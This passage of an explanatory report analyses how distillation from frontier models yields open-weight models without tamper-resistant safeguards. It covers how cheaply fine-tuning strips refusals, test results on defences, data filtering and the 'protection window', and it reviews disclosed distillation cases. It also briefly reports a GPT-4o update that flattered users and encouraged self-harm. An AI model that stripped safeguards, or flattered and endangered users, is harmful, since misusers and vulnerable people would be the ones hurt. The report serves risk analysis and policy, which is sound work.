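# Distillation from frontier models as a source of open-weight models without tamper-resistant safeguards

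## What distillation and model safeguards are

Distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, the outputs are nearly always text. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce the answers. The teacher is normally stronger than the student and often larger. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two need not have similar internal structures, since only text passes between them. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. However, it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, including those of closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

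Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers it to customers as a service. Distillation that breaks the teacher model's terms of use is unauthorised distillation, which companies call a "distillation attack". Companies disagree about which firms have done it.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through a chat page or a programming interface. If a student model gains much of a closed teacher model's ability and the student's developer then publishes its weights, people can use that ability without the protections around the teacher.

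### Where a teacher's outputs enter training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Training runs in stages and adjusts the model's weights to improve these probabilities.

In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles example requests with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. People can write these examples, but a teacher model writes them faster and for less money, and this is where distillation is mainly used.

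In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but people have traditionally rated qualities such as helpfulness. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers and then reinforcement learning, sometimes over several rounds, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. DeepSeek trained R1 in three such rounds, using the model from one round to generate better fine-tuning data for the next.

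A teacher model can be used in three ways, most often to write answers for the student to copy. If the teacher is a reasoning model, it first writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working in which it breaks up the problem, tries approaches and discards some. Traces are valuable training text because they contain the method as well as the result. Most closed services now return only a summary of the trace.

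A teacher model can also grade the student's work. The student makes several attempts at a task, the teacher scores them or picks the best, and reinforcement learning uses these judgements as the reward. The teacher then shapes the student's behaviour without the student copying its text. The teacher can also write the tasks, such as a few thousand programming exercises with tests, which the student attempts by trial and error. Scores and tasks are outputs too, so these uses also count as distillation in the broad sense, but they leave less of the teacher's wording in the training data.

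### Matching probabilities and copying text

The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to move what a large, cumbersome network had learned into a small one that was cheap to run. They trained the small network to match the probabilities that the large one assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot, and such ratios carry information about how the large network generalises. To make the small probabilities count, they divided the network's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities:

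qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature (T) flattens the distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller student network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned about them only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

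An outsider who queries a commercial language model usually cannot do this, because the service returns text and keeps the probabilities back. The version that matters for closed teachers goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who worked on machine translation. They first applied the older method word by word, with the teacher's full distribution as the target at each position. Then they tried something simpler:

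1. Train a teacher.
2. Run it over the training sentences and keep the best translation it finds for each.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data.

The student's side of this needs nothing from the teacher except its text. For a question x and a teacher's answer ŷ of J tokens, the loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −Σⱼ log p(ŷⱼ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 1 to J

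where p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the question is at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the teacher's answer is "100 degrees Celsius". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum looks like this before and after some training:

| Token of the teacher's answer | Student's probability, before | −log p | Student's probability, after | −log p |
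|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Celsius | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| (end of answer) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Loss** | | **2.41** | | **1.02** |

More than half of the initial loss comes from "Celsius", where the student had put most of its probability on something else, so the training signal is strongest there. The total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the whole answer, which rises from 0.09 to about 0.36. Under the 2015 method, the student would have learned more from the same position, perhaps that the teacher gave 0.95 to "Celsius", 0.04 to "C" and almost nothing to "Fahrenheit", whereas from text it learns only which token the teacher chose. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) explains that copying the single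 most likely answer is the limiting case of the 2015 method as the temperature approaches zero.

Kim and Rush trained student translation models on just one of the teacher's translations of each sentence. In German–English, that translation accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A student with two layers of 500 units still roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000, and it ran ten times faster. This method, called sequence-level distillation, has become common practice for language models. Javaheri and colleagues treat it as equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers.

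### Safeguards before and after a download

Developers of closed models use several layers of safeguards because they assume that any one layer will sometimes fail. Refusal training, done during fine-tuning, makes the model decline harmful requests. Filters are separate programs, run by the service, that check the model's inputs and outputs and block those that look dangerous. Account monitoring covers identity checks, usage logs and bans. These safeguards can fail even on the developer's own servers. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

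Publishing the weights removes most of these layers. A developer can release its filters alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes them as trivial for a user to disable. The developer can't monitor accounts, because a model running on someone else's machine sends no traffic back. It also can't withdraw a flawed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

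Refusal training still works after a model is downloaded because its effects are stored in the weights, but it does not survive much further training. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can erode them, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *TamperBench*, a test suite for such attacks.

An open-weight model is tamper-resistant to the extent that further training cannot easily remove its safeguards or restore dangerous knowledge that the developer took out. Anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious.

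### How developers attempt tamper resistance, and how far it holds

One approach trains the model against the attack it will later face. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack is less effective but ordinary skills stay intact, and repeats the cycle many times. A related technique, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity. It preserves the patterns that benign text produces and pushes the patterns that harmful text produces away from their original form, to disrupt the model's processing of it.

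Tamper-resistant safeguards have performed poorly so far. Their developers often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of examples.

Hossain and colleagues ran the most systematic of these outside checks. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences built in, against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack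 that raised its score most. One defence, TAR, lowered this score by 0.12 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but few developers would use it because it also cut accuracy on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

The same team also tried a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under this attack. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought any model's score below 0.82. Most of their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones without added defences, at 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with.

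The other approach, which has better evidence behind it, tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents on biology that could assist a weapons programme. They first checked documents against a list of suspect terms. The stricter version of the filter removed any document containing two or more of these terms, which eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

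The filtered models scored poorly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge and showed no loss on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so their negative results do not apply to it.

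Filtering also has limits. A model can still use the filtered-out knowledge when someone supplies it in the prompt, for example by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Their models were also small and well short of the state of the art. Filtering's effectiveness may also depend on how a developer carries it out. Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt at filtering for gpt-oss. They judge that filtering works for whole fields of science but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

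An attack that needs many fine-tuning steps can still be cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right text to train on might slow an attacker down more, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

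## Why one unprotected release can defeat another's tamper resistance

Tamper resistance makes one particular model harder to misuse. A misuser usually wants a capability, such as help with a laboratory procedure, and will use whichever model is the easiest way to get it. Protecting one model well may therefore deter nobody if people can download an unprotected model of similar ability.

### The cheaper of two routes

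Someone who wants a dangerous capability from an open-weight model can tamper with a protected model, at cost T, or obtain a comparable model without tamper resistance, at cost U. "Comparable" here means about as useful for the harmful task in question, whatever the two models' general benchmark scores. The misuser takes the cheaper route, so the capability costs

C = min(T, U)

These costs include more than money. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), an early proposal for tamper resistance, aimed to increase the computing power, data and talent that a misuser would need. U is rarely zero, because most open models have some refusal training to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest ones also need substantial hardware and expertise to run. Concordia AI, a safety organisation,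 wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

Suppose developer A releases a protected model that costs $5,000 to tamper with. At first the only alternative is to train a similar model from scratch for $2 million. Developer B then releases a comparable model without tamper resistance, which costs $300 to download, set up and strip of its refusals. With these invented numbers, a hundredfold improvement in A's safeguards has the following effect:

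| Situation | Cost of tampering with A's model | Cost of the cheapest alternative | What the misuser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B's release, original safeguards | $5,000 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Before B's release, safeguards 100 times stronger | $500,000 | $2 million | $500,000 |
| After B's release, original safeguards | $5,000 | $300 | $300 |
| After B's release, safeguards 100 times stronger | $500,000 | $300 | $300 |

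Before B's release, the improvement raises the misuser's cost a hundredfold. Afterwards it makes no difference, and neither would any further improvement.

Even without B, the cost of training the same model afresh limits how much protection tamper resistance can give, because nobody will spend more than that to remove a safeguard. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open models and biological weapons, illustrates this with Evo2, a model trained on DNA sequences at an estimated cost of $10 million. If training costs keep falling at recent rates, an equivalent model will cost less than $100,000 within about four years. An unprotected release lowers the limit much faster, because the misuser then pays only to download a model that someone else paid to train.

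Something similar has already happened with image generators. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how people use open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. The paper notes that even if developers find robust safeguards for future models, people will keep misusing the models already in circulation.

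The unprotected alternative can also be a modified copy of the protected model. As Tse and colleagues observe, ordinary users don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can do it and upload the result for everyone. Only that team has to put in the full effort of tampering. T can therefore keep the capability out of general reach only if it deters the best-resourced group willing to publish its work, which is much harder than deterring a typical misuser.

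### The protection window

The protection window is the time between a tamper-resistant release and the first comparable open release without tamper resistance. The safeguards can be useful for at most this long. They may fail sooner, because tampering also takes fewer resources over time.

The same essay combines two estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about three times a year, and hardware gives about 1.4 times more performance per dollar each year. Together they reduce costs by about 4.2 times a year. If tampering costs T₀ at release and costs fall by a factor g each year, a misuser with budget b can afford it after

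t = ln(T₀ / b) / ln g years

Protection lasts for t or for the protection window, whichever is shorter. Take a misuser with $10,000 and costs that fall 4.2 times a year. Suppose, again with invented lags, that a comparable unprotected model would appear after 18 months without distillation and after 8 months with it:

| Cost of tampering at release | Time until it falls to $10,000 | Protection with an 18-month lag | Protection with an 8-month lag |
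|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| $500,000 | 33 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| $50 million | 71 months | 18 months | 8 months |

Distillation removes ten months of protection from the two stronger safeguards but none from the weakest, which would have failed before either release. Distillation therefore matters more as tamper resistance improves.

Existing safeguards are closer to the values in the top row, or below them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 fine-tuning steps, which the essay estimates would cost about $200, so a misuser with $10,000 would face no delay. For a safeguard to hold against that budget for three years, breaking it would have to cost roughly $700,000 at release, or about $27,000 if only hardware improved. The lower figure may be more accurate, because the $700,000 figure assumes that costs fall as fast as they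 do for training new models, and tampering with an existing model may not get cheaper as quickly. The $200 estimate also comes from small models. Larger ones cost more per step but may need fewer steps because they learn more from each example, and the essay reports finding no published measurements of how the total cost changes with size.

### Three claims behind the argument

Distillation shortens the protection window only if all three of these claims are true:

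1. The harmful capability passes from teacher to student.
2. The teacher's safeguards do not.
3. The student's developer adds no tamper resistance of its own.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the first two claims in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it wrote that competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. It also wrote that the resulting models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if their developers publish the weights.

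The capability claim has to hold for the harmful task itself. A developer who trains a student model on a teacher's answers about programming may get a model that writes excellent code but is little better at virology than before. General benchmark scores could then rise without changing the protection window for biological misuse.

A weaker claim about safeguards than Anthropic's would still support the argument. A student model trained on a closed model's text can't acquire its filters or account checks, but it can learn to refuse if the training data contains refusals. Later experiments test how often this happens. A student that learned only to refuse would still count as unprotected here, since refusal training is so easy to undo. The argument fails at this step only if the student also becomes hard to tamper with, or never acquires the dangerous knowledge.

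The best evidence that developers add no tamper resistance comes from their own documentation. Casper and colleagues reviewed reports on ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of deliberate tampering. Six reports described some selection of training data for safety, though some of these described it for later stages of training, where it may do less to prevent tampering. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also use methods they don't report.

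Tamper resistance has what the essay on biological weapons calls a "single-defector" problem. Every developer of a comparable open model has to adopt it, because one unprotected model is enough to defeat the protection of the others. Casper and colleagues judge that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models. Developers' practice could change. Tse and colleagues recommend filtering hazardous content from training data, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and as open weights only after safety evaluations. Staging delays when misusers can download a model, but it does not make the weights harder to tamper with afterwards.

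An unprotected release undermines other developers' safeguards regardless of how the model was built. Distillation matters here only if it makes such a release happen earlier or makes the released model better at harmful tasks.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The minimum-cost argument is closely related to the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues developed for open models in 2024. Marginal risk is the additional risk that a release creates beyond what people can already do with existing technology, closed models or some other baseline. To assess it, an analyst works through six steps:

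1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new or adapted defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to depict specific people. They made the judgement on software flaws in early 2024 and expected such ratings to change as models improved. They also assessed seven earlier misuse studies and found that six left out steps needed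 to assess marginal risk, so those six could not show by themselves that open models increased the risk. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Whether tamper resistance appears worthwhile depends on which models a release is compared with. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with three open models already available to download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test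 of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models performed comparably. Similar scores don't guarantee that models are equally useful in a laboratory, but if the test is a fair guide to the harmful task, making gpt-oss harder to tamper with would have gained little, because a misuser could have used the DeepSeek or Kimi model instead.

Tamper resistance keeps some of its value where the unprotected model is clearly worse at the harmful task. A misuser who can manage with the weaker model will download it, but one who needs more ability must still spend T removing the protected model's safeguards. Tamper resistance can also keep some value where the unprotected model is harder to run, even if both models give the same answers. For example, the protected model might run on a laptop while the unprotected one needs a rack of specialised chips.

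Developers can underestimate risk when they assess the marginal risk of each release separately. Tse and colleagues accept that a model that only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but they warn that small increases across successive releases can add up. For example, if each of five releases cuts a misuser's costs by 20% compared with the one before, the costs fall to about a third of their original level. Marginal-risk reasoning also weakens every developer's motive to add tamper resistance, since each can point to the unprotected models its rivals have already released.

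Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, cover threats that nobody has foreseen, or make developers coordinate. The lack of coordination matters most for tamper resistance, because one developer's release becomes the baseline for all the others.

### What a delay is worth

Even a short protection window may be worth the effort if people use the time well. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers" because trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading is less realistic. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* describes a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. The buffer often begins before the protection window, since a closed model may demonstrate the capability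 months before anyone releases a protected open one. Tamper resistance can extend the buffer by keeping the open model's dangerous capabilities out of general reach.

How much the extra months help depends on the defence. Software companies can use a few months to find and repair flaws with the same models that attackers will later have. Requiring DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, which Tse and colleagues mention, may take much longer if it needs new law. The essay on biological weapons used three years as its illustrative target. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call for more work on such defences to complement limits on the models themselves.

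Some open-weight developers already base their plans on delay. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Mira Murati's AI company Thinking Machines, proposes staged releases and support for defenders. Distillation that cuts the delay from eighteen months to eight matters little if defenders can prepare within eight months, but it could leave them unprepared if they need a year.

### How long the lag would be without distillation

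Distillation shortens the protection window by however much longer the lag would have been without it. Nobody can directly observe what the lag would have been, and informed opinion on it differs widely. Anthropic writes that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but doesn't estimate how much later those advances would otherwise have come. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer and uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips.

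*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post, disagrees. It argues that a frontier model's outputs give a student a useful start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese developers' progress, and that losing them would not slow that progress much. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, predicts a temporary setback for developers that rely on distillation. It expects independent companies to suffer most, since large technology companies have valuable data of their own. Developers can also catch up by replicating published innovations, one of the approaches Epoch AI considers in *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

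The window ends for everyone at the first comparable unprotected release, so the average slowdown across developers does not determine how long it lasts. In the earlier example, developer B needs 8 months with distillation and 18 without it. If another developer that does not distil will publish a comparable unprotected model after 10 months, stopping B's distillation extends the window by only two months. It would extend the window by the full ten only if every other developer able to release within 18 months also depended on distillation.

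Cutting off access to closed models might not stop distillation. Nathan Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained its first model, Inkling, partly on data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If an open teacher gained some of its ability from a closed model, its outputs can pass that ability to further students after the closed model's developer has cut off access.

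## What developers disclose about training on other models' outputs

Developers know which models' outputs they trained on, so their papers, model cards and datasets are the most direct evidence of distillation. These disclosures begin in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when three teams published training recipes that later developers adapted.

### Alpaca, Vicuna and Orca

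In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on outputs from an OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 family. They started with 175 human-written tasks and used the OpenAI model to generate similar tasks and answers, producing 52,000 examples. The queries cost less than $500. The team allowed only non-commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

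Vicuna followed within weeks. Its developers, mostly at American universities, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats. Because they used existing conversations, they didn't need to query ChatGPT for training data.

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers argued that models trained on another model's outputs copied the teacher's style better than its reasoning. To teach their 13-billion-parameter model, Orca, to reason, they instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step. They trained Orca first on about five million answers from ChatGPT and then on one million from GPT-4, whose explanations were longer. Developers now value reasoning traces for much the same purpose.

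### Reuters' reviews of Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed over 300 documents from China for a November 2026 article, which ran in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents included research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and official policy. They describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. They also describe companies building software to automate this work, and specialist workers preparing the material for training smaller Chinese models. Reuters concludes that distillation in China has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

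A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once. A team can then keep the answer and use it to train a local system.

The government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models. In January 2026, for example, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. Manufacturers could do this with a Chinese teacher model.

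The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't measure how widespread. Reuters does not explain how it chose the documents, or how many of them describe training on the outputs of American models rather than distillation in general. The documents also differ in strength, since a paper that names the teacher model and gives the number of examples is much better evidence than a job advertisement for data workers.

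Reuters had published a narrower review in July of more than 80 papers and patents from institutions linked to the Chinese military or security services. According to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters found about two dozen more cases when it checked the literature.

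In one of these papers, researchers in a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Both teacher models were cheap and well behind the frontier, and each student model did one narrow job. These cases show that military researchers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, but they are weak evidence about how general-purpose open models gain their abilities.

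### What the underlying papers add

Reuters' earliest academic example is *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers tried to reproduce the abilities of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers that showed reflection and self-correction, and used GPT-4o mini to translate them into Chinese. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

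They built this bilingual set to test whether training on mathematical reasoning changed the model's behaviour on other subjects. For mathematics, they used a different student, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, and trained it in two rounds. The first round used competition problems with solutions that GPT-4o mini had made longer and more detailed, and the second used the reasoning they had collected from o1. The student then solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

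The paper is unusually frank, but it is unclear which model was the teacher. Huang and colleagues mostly call it o1, but their results section describes the student as a distilled o1-mini. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, also identifies the teacher as o1-mini. The student narrowly beat o1-preview but, if this is right, remained far behind its teacher, since o1-mini solved 21 of the same 30 problems. The review also says that, because OpenAI hid the reasoning traces, the team prompted the model to expand the summary it returned. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that, because of OpenAI's terms of use, they will not fully disclose how they distilled its models.

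Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DistilQwen2.5*, started with questions and answers from public datasets and from Alibaba's own collection, and used stronger models to improve them in four ways:

1. Expansion: a teacher writes new questions of the same type and answers them. A request to summarise Newton's first law might lead to one about Kepler's third.
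2. Rewriting: the teacher rewords existing questions without changing their meaning. For logic, mathematics and code, it also writes answers that show the working.
3. Selection: a model picks the pairs that seem most informative and most likely to help with similar tasks.
4. Verification: a model checks each newly written pair for factual errors.

The team used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to process the text in every language except Chinese, for which it used Alibaba's closed Qwen-max. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the text. After that, it trained them to match the token probabilities of larger Qwen models, whose weights Alibaba has. Alibaba publicly released the finished models and a large processed dataset.

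These are small offshoots of Qwen2.5, so the paper does not show that Alibaba trained its main Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. Most of the 7-billion-parameter student's ability predates the distillation. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 31.4 to 34.8 after training on the text, then to 34.9 after the team matched the probabilities. Even the first gain can't be credited to OpenAI alone, because the text came partly from Qwen-max and existing datasets.

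Reuters' third case is a February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate them. Reuters' description closely matches *AgentConductor* (2026), in which an "orchestrator" model decides which agents act at each step and which earlier outputs they receive, while other models write the code.

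### American developers as students

American companies train on each other's outputs too. In spring 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Grok. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*, he first called this a general practice among AI companies. He also said it was standard to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, which could refer to testing as well as training. His answer of "partly" does not indicate how much distillation xAI did.

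American models also gain capability from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab's announcement of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, confirms the Axios report that some of its training data came from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In *Inkling* (2026), the developers write that they began post-training, the stages after pretraining, with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". They do not name the other models.

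According to the announcement, the developers pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on the open models' outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. They state that the fine-tuning used only a small fraction of the computing power and that most of it went into reinforcement learning. Press accounts differ on when the training on other models' outputs happened. Axios places it in the final phase of training, while The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* mentions the pretraining phase. The Indian Express also reports that the company plans to produce all the post-training data for its next model itself.

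The formal documentation for Inkling is much less informative than the announcement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists public data, third-party data, and "synthetically generated or augmented" data, but does not name a source model. The company's *Training Data Documentation*, which covers its systems in general, is no more specific. Anyone who checked only these two documents would not learn that Kimi K2.5 was involved, so surveys of model cards can miss distillation that a developer has disclosed elsewhere.

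### How capability arrives at second hand

A developer can benefit from a closed model without querying it, for example by using public datasets. Alibaba's starting material for DistilQwen2.5 included a corrected version of the Alpaca dataset and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million examples written mostly by GPT-4. The project therefore already contained OpenAI outputs that other people had collected years earlier when Alibaba's researchers began querying GPT-4 themselves. Closing the accounts used to collect those outputs would not have removed them from circulation.

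Private chat logs are another source of model outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying records of conversations between closed models and legitimate customers. This resembles Vicuna's method, except that the logs are sold and the public cannot inspect them. The closed model's developer may not notice anything unusual, because the customers were using the service normally.

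The third route is to use an open model as the teacher, whose licence determines what a developer may do with the outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allows people to distil it, as DeepSeek did to make a set of smaller models. Meta's early Llama licences prohibited using the outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, released in 2024, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict training other models on Inkling's outputs. The lab suggests using a smaller version, Inkling-Small, to generate synthetic data for other models.

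An open model can pass on its abilities through its weights as well. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says Moonshot released the model so that others could explore, refine and deploy it.

A permissive licence does not show where the open model's abilities came from. NVIDIA's documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists the labelling method for the model's training data as "Undisclosed". The Trump administration has alleged that Moonshot built a later model, Kimi K3, through distillation, which Moonshot denies. The public documents do not establish whether Kimi K2.5 was trained on a closed model's outputs. If it was, some of the closed model's ability may have passed to Inkling, and could pass to models trained on Inkling's outputs.

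These routes affect the protection window differently. A dataset of a closed model's answers can help a developer release an ability that nobody could previously download. When the teacher is an open model without tamper resistance, misusers can already download it, so a student that only equals it does not end the window earlier. The student adds risk if it is better than its teacher at a harmful task or runs on cheaper hardware. Inkling is the best-documented large release here, but its disclosed teachers were all open models. It shows how easily capability spreads between open developers, and is weak evidence that distillation from closed models brings forward the first unprotected release.

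### What disclosures cannot show

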